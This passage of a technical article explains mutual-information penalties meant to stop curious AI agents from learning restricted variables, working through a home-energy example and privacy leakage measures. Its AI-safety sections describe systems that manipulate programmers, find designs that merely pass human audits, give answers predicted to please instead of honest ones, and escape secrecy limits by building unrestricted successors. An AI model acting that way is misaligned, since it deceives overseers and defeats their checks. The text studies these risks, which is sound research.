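# Mutual-information penalties on what a curious AI agent learns about restricted variables

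## Curious agents, their beliefs and mutual information

In machine learning, a curious agent is a program that earns reward for reducing its uncertainty about the world. Designers add this reward when success is rare, because an agent that moves at random may never reach the one state that is rewarded, while an agent that seeks informative observations explores more widely. A mutual-information penalty reduces the curiosity reward according to how much of the agent's new knowledge concerns the restricted variables, written F, which the designers have declared off limits. The permitted variables, written G, are the ones the designers want the agent to learn about.

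The agent's belief is its probability distribution over whatever it does not know. A simple program may store this belief as a table of probabilities, while a neural network holds it in its internal state, where it is much harder to read. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Few experiments have applied a mutual-information penalty directly to a curious agent's beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from related work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) under privacy constraints, on learning data representations that leave out attributes such as sex or race, and on Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies how to choose which experiment to run next.

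### Two bits that usually agree

Let G and F each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree nine times in ten. G might represent whether the heating in a house is on, and F whether anybody is at home. An agent that manages the house's energy has good reason to learn G, but the residents may prefer that it not learn F.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For an unknown X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

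H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a belief with 0.9 on one value and 0.1 on the other has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The agent starts with an even belief about F, which has an entropy of 1 bit. It then reads G, finds the heating on, and puts 0.9 on somebody being at home. This removes 0.531 bits of its uncertainty about F, even though it never looked at F.

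KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions over the same unknown:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are identical, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves from the convexity of x log x. When P is the agent's new belief and Q its old one, the divergence is the information gain from that observation. Moving from an even belief about F to the 0.9 belief again gives 0.531 bits. The order matters, since swapping the two beliefs gives 0.737 bits.

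Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one unknown from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, after learning Y. It equals the KL divergence of the true joint distribution of X and Y from the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is therefore symmetric, and zero exactly when X and Y have nothing to do with each other. For a fair bit seen through a channel that flips it with probability δ, the value in bits is 1 − h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin with bias δ. With δ = 0.1 that is 0.531.

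Mutual information measures the average reduction in uncertainty, so a particular observation can still leave the observer less certain. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and X is 1 if at least one lands heads. The entropy of X is 0.811 bits. Learning that the first coin landed tails raises the entropy to 1 bit, because X then depends only on the second coin. Learning that it landed heads determines X and lowers the entropy to zero. The average entropy after seeing the first coin is therefore half a bit. Information gain measured by KL divergence is positive for both outcomes (0.208 bits for tails). A penalty based on the drop in entropy would therefore reward the agent for seeing tails, while one based on KL divergence would not, though the two penalties have the same expected value.

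Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y once Z is known, averaged over the values of Z. It can be larger than I(X;Y). For example, suppose X and Z are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Y alone gives no information about X, but Y and Z together determine X. An observation that reveals nothing about a restricted variable by itself can therefore reveal it fully to an agent that has made certain earlier observations.

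One theorem about these quantities recurs throughout the subject. Suppose X influences Y and Y influences Z, with no other route from X to Z. The data-processing inequality is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

To prove this, note that Y and Z jointly carry I(X;Y) bits about X, because Z depends on X only through Y and so adds nothing. The same total equals I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), and the last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). If the energy agent has a sensor that misreports G one time in ten, the sensor's reading carries 0.531 bits about G but only 0.320 about F, less than the 0.531 bits that G itself carries about F. MIT OpenCourseWare also has a sharper version for noisy channels, with a factor of (1 − 2δ)². Applied to F and G, it implies that any observation that depends on G alone carries at most 0.64 bits about F for each bit about G.

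### What an observation is worth

An agent choosing where to look does not yet know what it will see, so it has to work with an expected information gain. Write h for the history and o for the coming observation. The expected gain about F is the average, over the observations the agent considers possible, of the KL divergence from its present belief to its next one:

Σₒ p(o|h) Σ_f p(f|h,o) log [p(f|h,o)/p(f|h)].

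The product p(o|h) p(f|h,o) is the joint probability of f and o. Splitting the logarithm into two terms turns the sum into the present entropy of F minus its expected entropy after the observation. This difference is I(F;o | history), so the expected information gain about F equals the mutual information between F and the observation. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work. The identity holds when the average is over the agent's own forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the agent's actual gains will average to a different value.

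The derivation holds for any F. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note that an experimenter can define an expected information gain for almost any quantity, such as a model parameter, a function of several parameters or a future prediction, as long as some process can simulate the quantity and the observation together. A designer can therefore measure the expected information gain about G and about F separately. Outside small examples, the designer must estimate these gains, which takes a lot of computation. They also require a complete model. Rainforth and colleagues warn that an experimenter who updates beliefs only about the target loses information that later choices need.

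In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) built agents that gather information about a single target variable. In one case, the agent chose which sensors to consult to find a person's position in a shopping mall. The agents never compute a belief explicitly. They earn 1 for correctly predicting the target and 0 otherwise. For a target with n possible values, the expected reward, shifted by a constant, is within log(e + n − 1) − 1 nats of the negative entropy. For a single bit, the gap is at most 0.31 nats, against a maximum entropy of 0.69. The method needs the target's true value during training, which is easy to supply for a permitted variable but may be awkward for a restricted one.

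### Curiosity as a reward

The standard early implementation for neural networks is VIME, short for variational information maximizing exploration (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The agent has a network that predicts the environment's next state and keeps a probability distribution over its own weights. After each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus η times the KL divergence from its old distribution over weights to the new one. The designer tunes η by hand to set the strength of the incentive to explore. On simulated control tasks that give no reward until the agent succeeds, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley, VIME performed significantly better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls, which almost never reached the goal.

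For one class of problems, the weight on information gain does not need tuning. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, considered an agent that can observe a hidden, unchanging state, at a cost per observation, and must then commit to a decision. They used active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference, and in which agents choose actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. They proved that, over a finite horizon without discounting, minimising expected free energy gives the same policy as maximising ordinary reward plus expected information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 on the gain when it is measured in nats. The value of an observation is its information gain plus the expected value of acting well afterwards, minus its cost. They extended the proof to problems in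 which the agent also moves, provided its observations leave the hidden state unchanged.

That may not fully settle the weight. In the five environments where Cooper and Velasquez compared weights, a weight of 1 earned the most reward in two and a weight of 0.5 in the other three. The designer also chooses the unit for task rewards, and doubling the rewards halves the relative importance of information, so choosing the unit still involves some of the old tuning. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, reached a compatible view by a different route. The information term makes up for a planner's failure to anticipate that it will learn from future observations, but it can also distract the agent from its task.

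An agent can instead be rewarded in proportion to its prediction error, which takes less computation and doesn't require a distribution over models. This reward is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent may keep watching a screen of random static because the static never becomes predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes this to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself.

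Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out the exact optimal behaviour for both kinds of reward in a small example. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes: inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then blanks the display, while play keeps the display producing random digits by a rule the agent already knows. An agent paid for surprise picks play, however heavily or lightly it discounts the future. An agent paid for information gain picks inspection at every finite horizon and every discount rate. (With an infinite horizon and no discounting the preference vanishes, because long silence slowly settles the question anyway and every policy ends up with the same 2 bits.)

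The same paper also tests other measures of how much a belief changes. Two of them score an experiment that reveals three bits one at a time higher than one that reveals four at once, because several small changes add up to more than one large one. Information gain scores the four bits higher, since its expected total does not depend on whether the evidence arrives in steps or all at once. This additivity is a good reason to measure what the agent learns about F in the same way.

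### Why plain curiosity does not avoid F

Suppose the energy agent earns reward for information about its whole environment, that is, about G and F together. The chain rule for mutual information splits its expected reward into two parts:

I(F,G;o | history) = I(F;o | history) + I(G;o | F, history).

The formula rewards both parts at the same rate, and none of its terms depends on which variable the designers meant to allow. The numbers for the two bits are as follows.

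| Observation | Bits about G | Bits about F | Bits about the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, read exactly | 1 | 0.531 | 1 |
| G, through a sensor wrong one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| F, read exactly | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, read exactly | 1 | 1 | 1.469 |

The agent can gain 1 bit by checking either whether the heating is on or whether anybody is at home. After one check, it can still gain 0.469 bits from the other, so it will do both if checking does not reduce its reward.

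Rewarding the agent only for learning about G does not solve this problem. Reading F exactly still provides 0.531 bits about G, as much as the cheap sensor does, so an agent whose access to G is poor or difficult will read F instead. Experimental designers leave nuisance parameters out of their objective, but doing the same with F only removes the direct reward for learning about it, so keeping the agent away from F also requires a penalty for learning about it.

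Agents of this kind already do scientific work. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, proposed candidate equations for an unknown system. A separate numerical program fitted the equations, weighed them against the data, and chose the next experiment by maximising the mutual information between its outcome and the pair (equation, parameters). The method had the lowest final prediction error on all four benchmarks. The chain rule splits this objective, like the energy agent's, into information about which equation is right and information about its parameters.

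*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader system, which receives datasets but no research question. The system asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, turns the answers into a belief, tests the hypothesis by running code on the data, and asks again. It computes the KL divergence between the two beliefs, and a hypothesis earns reward when the test moves the model's average belief across the midpoint between false and true. The 21 datasets covered subjects ranging from freshwater fish to fertility, mortgages and incarceration. A reversal of belief earned the same reward whether it was about fish or about who goes to prison. The reward does seem to track something real, since about two thirds of the findings that reversed the model's belief also surprised domain experts.

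The early version of AutoDiscovery measured every surprise against the language model's original belief, ignoring what the search had already found. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) compared those surprises with beliefs updated on earlier findings and found that 37.5% were spurious, meaning the system had been rewarded for conclusions its own results already implied. A penalty for learning about F needs the same correction, which is why I(F;o | history) is conditioned on the history. Otherwise the agent would be penalized repeatedly for learning the same fact.

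### Reasons for keeping an AI system ignorant

Privacy is the familiar reason to restrict a variable, as in the example of the house with the heating, but writers on AI safety have had another reason in mind. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) is named for a hypothetical limitation under which an AI system does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a deliberately crude way. Ideally the system would also prefer not to model that part, so that the limitation would survive if the system redesigned itself. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that does not model human minds in detail. Such a system would be worse at manipulating its programmers and less likely to run a simulation of a person so faithful that the simulation could itself suffer.

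According to Yudkowsky, nobody had at the time investigated how to build an exclusion of this kind, and he expected it to be difficult because most facts are linked to many others. A naive attempt to build a system that predicts everything in the world superbly except the contents of your basement might produce one with no official model of the basement but some other structure that serves the same purpose. Similarly, a program that must never learn whether 333 is prime has to avoid adding up its digits, and somebody may reveal the answer by asking it to multiply 3 by 111. Yudkowsky allowed that practical purposes might need only a good-enough exclusion, with some leakage and some loss of accuracy elsewhere. A mutual-information penalty is a natural way to interpret this, because it discourages the agent from learning about F without requiring that it learn nothing.

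*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that human preferences in particular belong among the restricted variables. One of its arguments concerns audits. Suppose a very capable AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system has no model of human judgement, the design's looking good to the inspectors is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does model human judgement, it may have found a design that merely looks good, which could be easier to find. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies past papers instead of the subject: the higher the mark, the less it reveals about what the pupil knows. In their terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the process that audits them.

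Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge a limit to the audit argument. Engineers who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system until its designs look better are themselves selecting for outputs that pass inspection, even if the system does not model people. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system rather than inside its search.

Their other main argument is about implementation mistakes. A system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and a bug changes how it depends. If the knowledge has low mutual information with human preferences, the faulty behaviour will probably be mostly unrelated to them too. A system that pursues puzzle solving without limit is bad, but far less so than one that encodes human values accurately and, because of a sign error, pursues their opposite. A good psychological model of people also makes it easier to deceive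 them or get past their security. The argument is plausible for the very worst outcomes, which do seem to require detailed knowledge of what people care about. It is weaker for ordinary accidents, since a system ignorant of human preferences can still do a great deal of damage by violating them.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge difficulties with their case and do not present it as decisive. It is unclear how to make good use of a system that does not model people, or how theorem proving and precise manufacturing would lead to a better future without somebody's values guiding them. Even abstract tasks leak information about people; a transit problem involves passengers, and puzzles reflect the people who made them. Explicit task specifications tend to omit things people care about, and the obvious remedy is a machine that infers what people meant, which requires modelling them. Modelling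 humans may also be the best way to perform well. Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system trained in an artificially generated world much less likely to acquire human models than one trained on human text and video. Research agents built on language models are of the second kind, so much of what they could know about human preferences is already in their initial beliefs, and a penalty on I(F;o | history) applies only to what their observations add.

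The essay also uses "mutual information" more loosely than a penalty would allow. The audit argument depends on low mutual information with the inspectors' judgement, while the argument from bugs depends on low mutual information with people's actual preferences. These are different variables, and neither comes with a probability distribution. To penalise an agent for what it learns about a restricted variable F, its designers must first describe F well enough to simulate it alongside the agent's observations, and for something like human preferences that description is itself a human model.

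## What exactly the penalty measures

Designers who want an agent to learn G and leave F alone can give it the objective

maximise E Σₜ [rₜ + β I(G;oₜ | hₜ) − λ I(F;oₜ | hₜ)].

At step t, rₜ is the task reward, oₜ is the observation, and hₜ is the history so far, including the action that produces the observation. The weight β has the same role as η in VIME. The weight λ is the reward the agent loses for each bit it learns about F, and the right value depends on how much permitted knowledge the designers are willing to lose. If the energy agent has no other task and β is 1, reading the heating exactly gives a reward of 1 − 0.531λ, and checking directly for people gives 0.531 − λ.

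The published objectives closest to this one control what somebody else learns. *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing* (Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz, 2022) considers a smartwatch wearer who sends a service provider the reading of one sensor at a time. She wants the provider to recognise quickly whether she is sitting, standing or walking, without finding out whether she is smoking or drinking. Each sensor reveals the two kinds of activity to different degrees, so choosing a sensor amounts to choosing an experiment. One of the paper's policies limits the mutual information between her secret, whether she is smoking or drinking, and everything she has sent. The energy agent's problem is almost the same, with the agent in the provider's place.

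Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, trained reinforcement-learning agents on task reward minus λ times the mutual information between a sensitive variable and the agent's actions. They too start from a limit on the mutual information, and treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier that training adjusts until the limit holds. Choosing a fixed λ instead does not guarantee any particular limit.

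### What the agent sees, keeps and shows

The objective above contains an acquisition penalty, which, summed over a run, penalizes I(history;F), the total information the agent's observations provide about F. A retention penalty applies instead to I(m;F), where m is the agent's internal state. Since the agent computes m from its history, the data-processing inequality gives I(m;F) ≤ I(history;F).

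A retention penalty can be zero even when the agent has acquired all the information in F. Suppose the energy agent reads an occupancy sensor, and training has made its encoder discard the reading. Then m carries 0 bits about F and the retention penalty is zero, but the agent's log of past observations still holds the full bit. Reinforcement-learning systems often keep such logs and train on them again. Anyone who obtains the log can read F from it, and so can a later version of the agent that trains on it without the penalty. An acquisition penalty would have counted the bit when the agent read the sensor.

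Acquisition penalties also have a drawback. If the only view of the thermostat comes from a camera that also shows the people in the room, an acquisition penalty applies to the whole picture, even if the encoder would have kept only the thermostat. If such data arrive whatever the agent does, the penalty can't influence what the agent chooses to observe, so of the two, only a retention penalty can have an effect.

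Cundy and Ermon's penalty applies later, to the agent's actions. If the actions depend on F only through m, then I(actions;F) ≤ I(m;F), so this is the weakest of the three requirements. In one of their tests, a virtual assistant connected its owner to websites through one of four servers, and the fastest server was the one that matched the owner's internet address. Without a penalty, the assistant always chose the fastest server, and each choice revealed 1.38 nats about the address, out of a possible 1.39. With the penalty, it used its first step to buy a private connection that made all four servers almost equally good, then used the same server whatever the address was. The leak fell to 0.0047 nats, even though the assistant could read the address throughout.

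The post *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI* goes further and allows only policies whose actions carry no information about a secret, such as a password. The AI system may watch its owner type the password, but it has to act as if it had not. The post points out that this is unstable, because a system that can rewrite itself could produce a successor without the restriction. The successor would not know the secret yet but could learn it. Yudkowsky wanted an exclusion to survive this kind of redesign, and a penalty on actions alone gives no reason to expect that it would.

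### One step or the whole run

The penalty arrives one step at a time, but the designers care about what the agent knows at the end. The chain rule connects the two. For two observations O₁ and O₂, start from the definition of mutual information, then subtract and add H(F|O₁):

I(F;O₁,O₂) = H(F) − H(F|O₁,O₂)

= [H(F) − H(F|O₁)] + [H(F|O₁) − H(F|O₁,O₂)]

= I(F;O₁) + I(F;O₂|O₁).

Repeating the step for a third observation and every later one gives

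I(F;history) = Σₜ I(F;oₜ | hₜ).

The agent's actions add no terms to this sum. The agent chooses each action from its history, perhaps with some randomness, so an action contains no information about F that the history did not already contain. Erdemir and colleagues use the same rule to turn a limit on the whole run into a running total of penalties.

Conditioning on the history matters most when observations reveal F only in combination. Suppose F is whether anybody is at home, and a smart lock records it by splitting the answer between two files. The first file holds a random bit O₁, and the second holds a bit O₂ chosen so that F = O₁ XOR O₂, where XOR is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. Each file alone carries 0 bits about F, and the two together carry 1. A penalty computed separately for each observation therefore totals 0 bits even if the agent reads both files and learns F.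 The conditional penalty is 0 bits for whichever file the agent opens first and 1 bit for the other.

Penalizing each reading separately also counts the same fact repeatedly. If the heating stays on, a hundred thermostat readings add up to a penalty of 53.1 bits, compared with 0.531 bits under the conditional version.

Cundy and Ermon's main penalty treats steps separately because it is meant for an adversary who sees a single action and wants the sensitive variable at that moment. That reason doesn't apply to a curious agent with a memory, which can combine its observations from different steps. Cundy and Ermon also list three stronger adversaries, each of whom learns at least as much as the one before. The first sees every action, the second also wants every past and future value of the variable, and the third also sees the non-sensitive state. The version of the penalty for the strongest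 adversary is an upper bound on all the others, and training can reduce it without a model of the environment, though the bound may be loose.

For a fixed F, the chain rule also implies that the expected penalties over a run sum to at most H(F), so once an agent has fully learned F, observing it again adds no penalty. This holds only if every step counts equally. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply rewards t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. If the penalty is discounted the same way, it is smaller the later the agent learns F. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a bit learned at step 100 is about 0.37 times the penalty for a bit learned at the start.

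### Charging only for what G does not already imply

Some of what the agent learns about F follows from G, which it is supposed to learn. Designers may want to penalize that part too, or they may accept it as a consequence of learning G and penalize only the rest. The marginal penalty I(F;o) includes that part, while the conditional penalty I(F;o|G) excludes it. The table gives both penalties for the energy agent before it has observed anything. It includes an alert that sounds when the heating and the occupancy do not match, which an energy-saving device might well have.

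| Observation | I(F;o), bits | I(F;o given G), bits |
|---|---|---|
| G, read exactly | 0.531 | 0 |
| G, through a sensor wrong one time in ten | 0.320 | 0 |
| F, read exactly | 1 | 0.469 |
| Alert when heating and occupancy disagree | 0 | 0.469 |

The conditional penalty is zero for any observation that depends on G alone, which seems to be what the designers want, but it is too small for observations that reveal F. It is calculated as if the agent already knew G, so an agent that starts by looking for people learns a full bit about F and is penalized for only 0.469 bits. With β and λ both equal to 1, looking for people then has a net value of 0.531 − 0.469 = 0.062 bits, so the agent has an incentive to spy on the residents to work out whether their heating is on. Under the marginal penalty, the same look has a net value of −0.469 bits.

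The alert shows the opposite weakness. It sounds one time in ten whether or not anybody is at home, so the marginal penalty is zero, even though the alert and G together determine F. Conditioning on the history corrects this, because the penalty then depends on what the agent has already seen. The penalty for the alert is zero before the agent has read G and 0.469 bits afterwards, while the penalty for G is 0.531 bits before the alert and 1 bit afterwards. The total is 1 bit in either order. Once the agent has read G, I(F;o | history) and I(F;o | history, G) are the same, so the conditional penalty is reasonable for an agent that starts out knowing G. In other cases, the history-conditioned marginal penalty seems the better default.

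In privacy work, this choice depends on what the adversary can see. Cundy and Ermon average over the non-sensitive state because their adversary does not observe it. They contrast this with earlier research on agents that hide their goals, which penalises I(action;goal | state) because the observer sees the state. For single-step decisions, they show that reducing their marginal penalty to zero amounts to demographic parity, the fairness rule that a decision be statistically independent of attributes such as race or gender.

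*Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI* shows that XOR also defeats a marginal condition on actions, which requires only that the output be independent of the secret. Suppose the system flips a coin in public and writes down the password XOR the coin. The output is independent of the password, but anyone who saw the coin can recover the password. The paper suggests requiring that the output carry no information about the secret even given an arbitrary function of the system's input. Taken literally, that is far too strong when the secret is part of the input. Suppose the system acts on a harmless random bit x, and the function is x XOR the secret. Given the value of that function, the action reveals the secret, so the requirement forbids the system from acting on x, or on anything else it sees. Designers therefore have to specify which knowledge to condition on, and G and the history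 are the obvious candidates.

### A rare disclosure and a steady trickle

Suppose F is now a 20-bit secret, roughly a six-digit alarm code, with every value equally likely. One experiment reveals the whole code 1% of the time and otherwise returns a blank. Another always returns a single bit of the code, but that bit is wrong 24.3% of the time. Both have a mutual information of 0.2 bits with the code, so the penalty is the same for both. Agents that run the first experiment in a thousand houses will learn about ten complete alarm codes, while the second will almost certainly reveal none.

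Min-entropy leakage, due to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, is the logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises a spy's average chance of guessing the secret in one try. The all-or-nothing experiment raises that chance from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, a leakage of 13.4 bits. The steady one raises it by a factor of 1.51, or 0.60 bits. Mutual information can even rank two leaks in the wrong order, as an example of Smith's shows. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) describes a version with a 64-bit secret, in which one program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time and another always reveals its last nine bits. A single guess succeeds more than one time in eight after the first program and only once in 2⁵⁵ tries after the second, yet the second has the higher mutual information. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative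 Information Flow* (2016) also covers a generalisation of min-entropy leakage called g-leakage, in which the designer specifies what the spy gains from each guess, for instance by allowing several tries.

Maximal leakage drops the assumption that the spy wants the whole secret. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the largest factor, in logarithms, by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret, including a randomised one. This sounds impossible to compute, but they prove that it equals

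log Σₒ max_f P(o|f),

where the maximum is over values of F that have positive probability. The formula does not use the probabilities of those values, which is convenient when nobody knows what the observer believed beforehand. Maximal leakage is never less than mutual information, and no fixed multiple of mutual information bounds it from above. It is also expensive to estimate. The number of samples needed grows without limit as the probability of the rarest value of F goes to zero.

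Maximal leakage still averages over outcomes. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that such averages can severely understate the risk from rare but revealing outputs. Pointwise maximal leakage is calculated separately for each outcome, as the logarithm of the largest factor by which that outcome raises the probability of any value of F. In the alarm code example, it is 20 bits when the code appears and 0 bits when the blank appears.

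Local differential privacy is stricter still. It limits how much the probability of any observation may change when one value of F replaces another. The all-or-nothing experiment fails at every finite limit, because a revealed code has probability 0.01 under one value of F and zero under all the others. It would still fail if it revealed the code only once in a billion runs, so a penalty based on this measure would be infinite however small the risk, and no benefit could outweigh it.

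The better-known form of differential privacy protects each record in a database by ensuring that the output hardly depends on whether that record is included. It does not prevent inference through correlations. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) retells an example in which a database releases the average heights of women of various nationalities. Anyone who already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can then work out her exact height, whether or not she is in the database. The energy agent infers occupancy from heating in much the same way, so differential privacy of this kind would not prevent the leak that the penalty is meant to reduce. In Cundy and Ermon's server example, an agent trained with differentially private noise still leaked 0.11 nats at the highest noise setting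 and earned a reward of 7.5, while the agent trained with their method leaked 0.004 nats and earned 8.10.

A criterion from research on robust experiments looks like a compromise. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* replaces mutual information with Sibson's α-mutual information, a family of measures that includes ordinary mutual information at α = 1. Near that value, it is approximately

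I(F;o) + ½(α − 1) Var[log p(F|o)/p(F)], in nats.

The paper uses α below 1, where the variance term lowers the measure for experiments whose information gain fluctuates. That is sensible for G, since it favours experiments that inform the agent dependably. For F, where the measure serves as a penalty, it reduces the penalty on experiments that usually reveal nothing and occasionally reveal everything. The designers need α above 1 there, which increases the penalty on such experiments. Issa and colleagues prove that as α goes to infinity, the measure becomes maximal leakage.

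| Measure, in bits | Whole code, 1% of the time | One unreliable bit, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Sibson, α = ½ | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| Mutual information | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sibson, α = 2 | 7.0 | 0.34 |
| Min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage | 13.4 | 0.60 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst outcome | 20 | 0.60 |
| Local differential privacy | no finite value | 1.64 |

A designer could instead cap the agent's belief in any single value of F. Erdemir and colleagues tried this alongside their limit on mutual information, and the cap hid the true secret better on synthetic data. But a cap can miss some of what the agent learns. In their example, a secret has three possible values, and beliefs of ½, ¼, ¼ and of ½, ½, 0 have the same maximum, even though the second set rules out one value.

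Mutual information is hard to defend for something like an alarm code, where a single disclosure does all the harm. It better suits a broad subject where the danger grows gradually with how much the agent knows. Human psychology may be such a subject, but it isn't clear that the mutual information exists in that case.

### Whose probabilities

Every figure above depends on a joint distribution of F and the observations, and the agent and its designers may use different ones. Suppose the agent's model treats heating and occupancy as unrelated. Under that model, the agent learns nothing about F from the thermostat, so a penalty computed from its beliefs is zero. Its designers, who know how often heating and occupancy agree, could recover 0.531 bits from its log. A penalty computed from the designers' distribution therefore measures what someone better informed than the agent could conclude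 from the same record, rather than what the agent would conclude.

A wrong model can also overstate what the agent learns. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* calls information gain computed under the experimenter's own model subjective. In its simulations, the experimenter assumed better-behaved noise than the data had. The resulting beliefs were overconfident, with credible intervals that contained the true values much less often than they should have. Saeidian and colleagues guard against this kind of error by requiring their limit to hold for every distribution in a chosen set.

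A harder problem is that the penalty cannot detect knowledge of something that never varies. Occupancy varies between houses and hours, so it can correlate with the heating, but the basic facts of human psychology are the same in every training run. If F has only one possible value, then H(F) = 0, so I(F;m) = 0 however much the agent knows about F.

This objection appears in the comments under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post is about AI systems that are trained to answer questions but learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Hiding information about humans might remove that shortcut. Christiano was sceptical, partly because the environment would inevitably leak some of that information and the training answers already reveal how people see the world. One commenter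 suggested designs under which a system forgets whatever it is told about some subject X, and linked to the secret-keeping post.

A reply there describes such designs as a game in which the model computes internal states, an adversary tries to extract facts about X from them, and training changes the model until the adversary fails. The game measures what the states reveal about X only if the adversary does not already know X. Mutual information guarantees this formally by making X a random variable that the adversary has not observed. When X is "what humans are like", the designers would have to repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different humans, which they cannot do. With a single world, an adversary trained to answer questions about humans learns the answers, and then does equally well whether or not it can see the model's state. Restricting the adversary's training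 time or computing power would stop it from memorising the answers, but the model might then encode information about X in a form that the weakened adversary cannot extract.

The objection does not apply to a curious agent with an explicit belief about F. Such an agent can be uncertain about a fixed fact, and I(F;o | history) is then well defined under its belief, just as a scientist can compute the expected information gain about a physical constant. (Fixed mathematical facts raise a separate difficulty, since an agent can learn them without observing anything.) But a neural network has no explicit belief about human nature, so an outside critic has to learn how the network encodes F, which requires examples in which F differs.

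Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) met the same obstacle in *How much do language models memorize?* when they tried to measure how much information a trained model holds about its training data. With one dataset and one model, there is no entropy to measure. They instead used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The information a model holds about a text is then how many bits shorter the text's shortest description becomes when the model is available. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimated it from the probability the model assigns to the text. On random strings, whose information content they knew, GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

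A penalty could in principle use such a measure, since it requires no ensemble. But to separate memorisation from general knowledge, Morris and colleagues subtract the information already in a reference model, and on real text their reference is a larger model trained on more data. If F is what humans are like, such a reference already contains F, so the measured amount is close to zero whatever the agent has learned. The adversary in the comment thread had the same problem. The designers would need a capable reference model that lacks information about humans, which is roughly what they were trying to build.

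Designers might answer the objection by training the agent in simulated worlds where F is random. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) offers some precedent for building the variation into a single training run. An auditor prepares many canaries, which are training examples planted for the test, and tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one. After training one model, the auditor uses its scores to guess which canaries were in the data. If the model retained nothing about them, about half the guesses would be right, and 600 correct out of 1,000 would happen by luck less than once in a billion audits. The method works because F consists of many small parts that can vary separately. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) says that a canary should strongly affect its own score and barely affect the others. Names, addresses and passwords could meet that condition,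 but human nature probably could not, because changing whether people feel envy, for example, would change a great deal else about them.

Independent randomisation can also remove the correlation that the penalty is supposed to detect. Suppose the energy agent's designers simulate many houses and set the occupancy of each by tossing a coin, without changing the heating. G and F are then unrelated in the simulation, so the agent incurs no penalty for reading the thermostat, even though the reading still reveals 0.531 bits about F in real houses. To keep the correlation, the simulator must carry each change in F through to everything F influences. The penalty will miss any influence that the designers leave out.

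The choice of worlds can raise or lower the measured information. In one example from *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, the secret is the three-digit combination of a door lock, and in every world a burglar tries the numbers from 0 upwards and gives up after 500. Seeing the burglar indoors then reveals about 1 bit about the combination, so the system may not react to him. If the burglar instead starts at 999 and works down to 501 in half of the worlds, his presence reveals nothing and the system is free to call the police, even though the actual house is the same.

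In another example, the secret is the design of a superweapon, and most of the imagined worlds are two-dimensional, with different physics and therefore different weapons. Any sign that the system knows ordinary physics counts as a leak, because it rules those worlds out. Simulated humans would present the same difficulty. The penalty would cover only slight differences if they closely resembled real humans, but if they differed a great deal, even the height of a doorway would count as information about F.

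## How an agent behaves when the penalty is computed exactly

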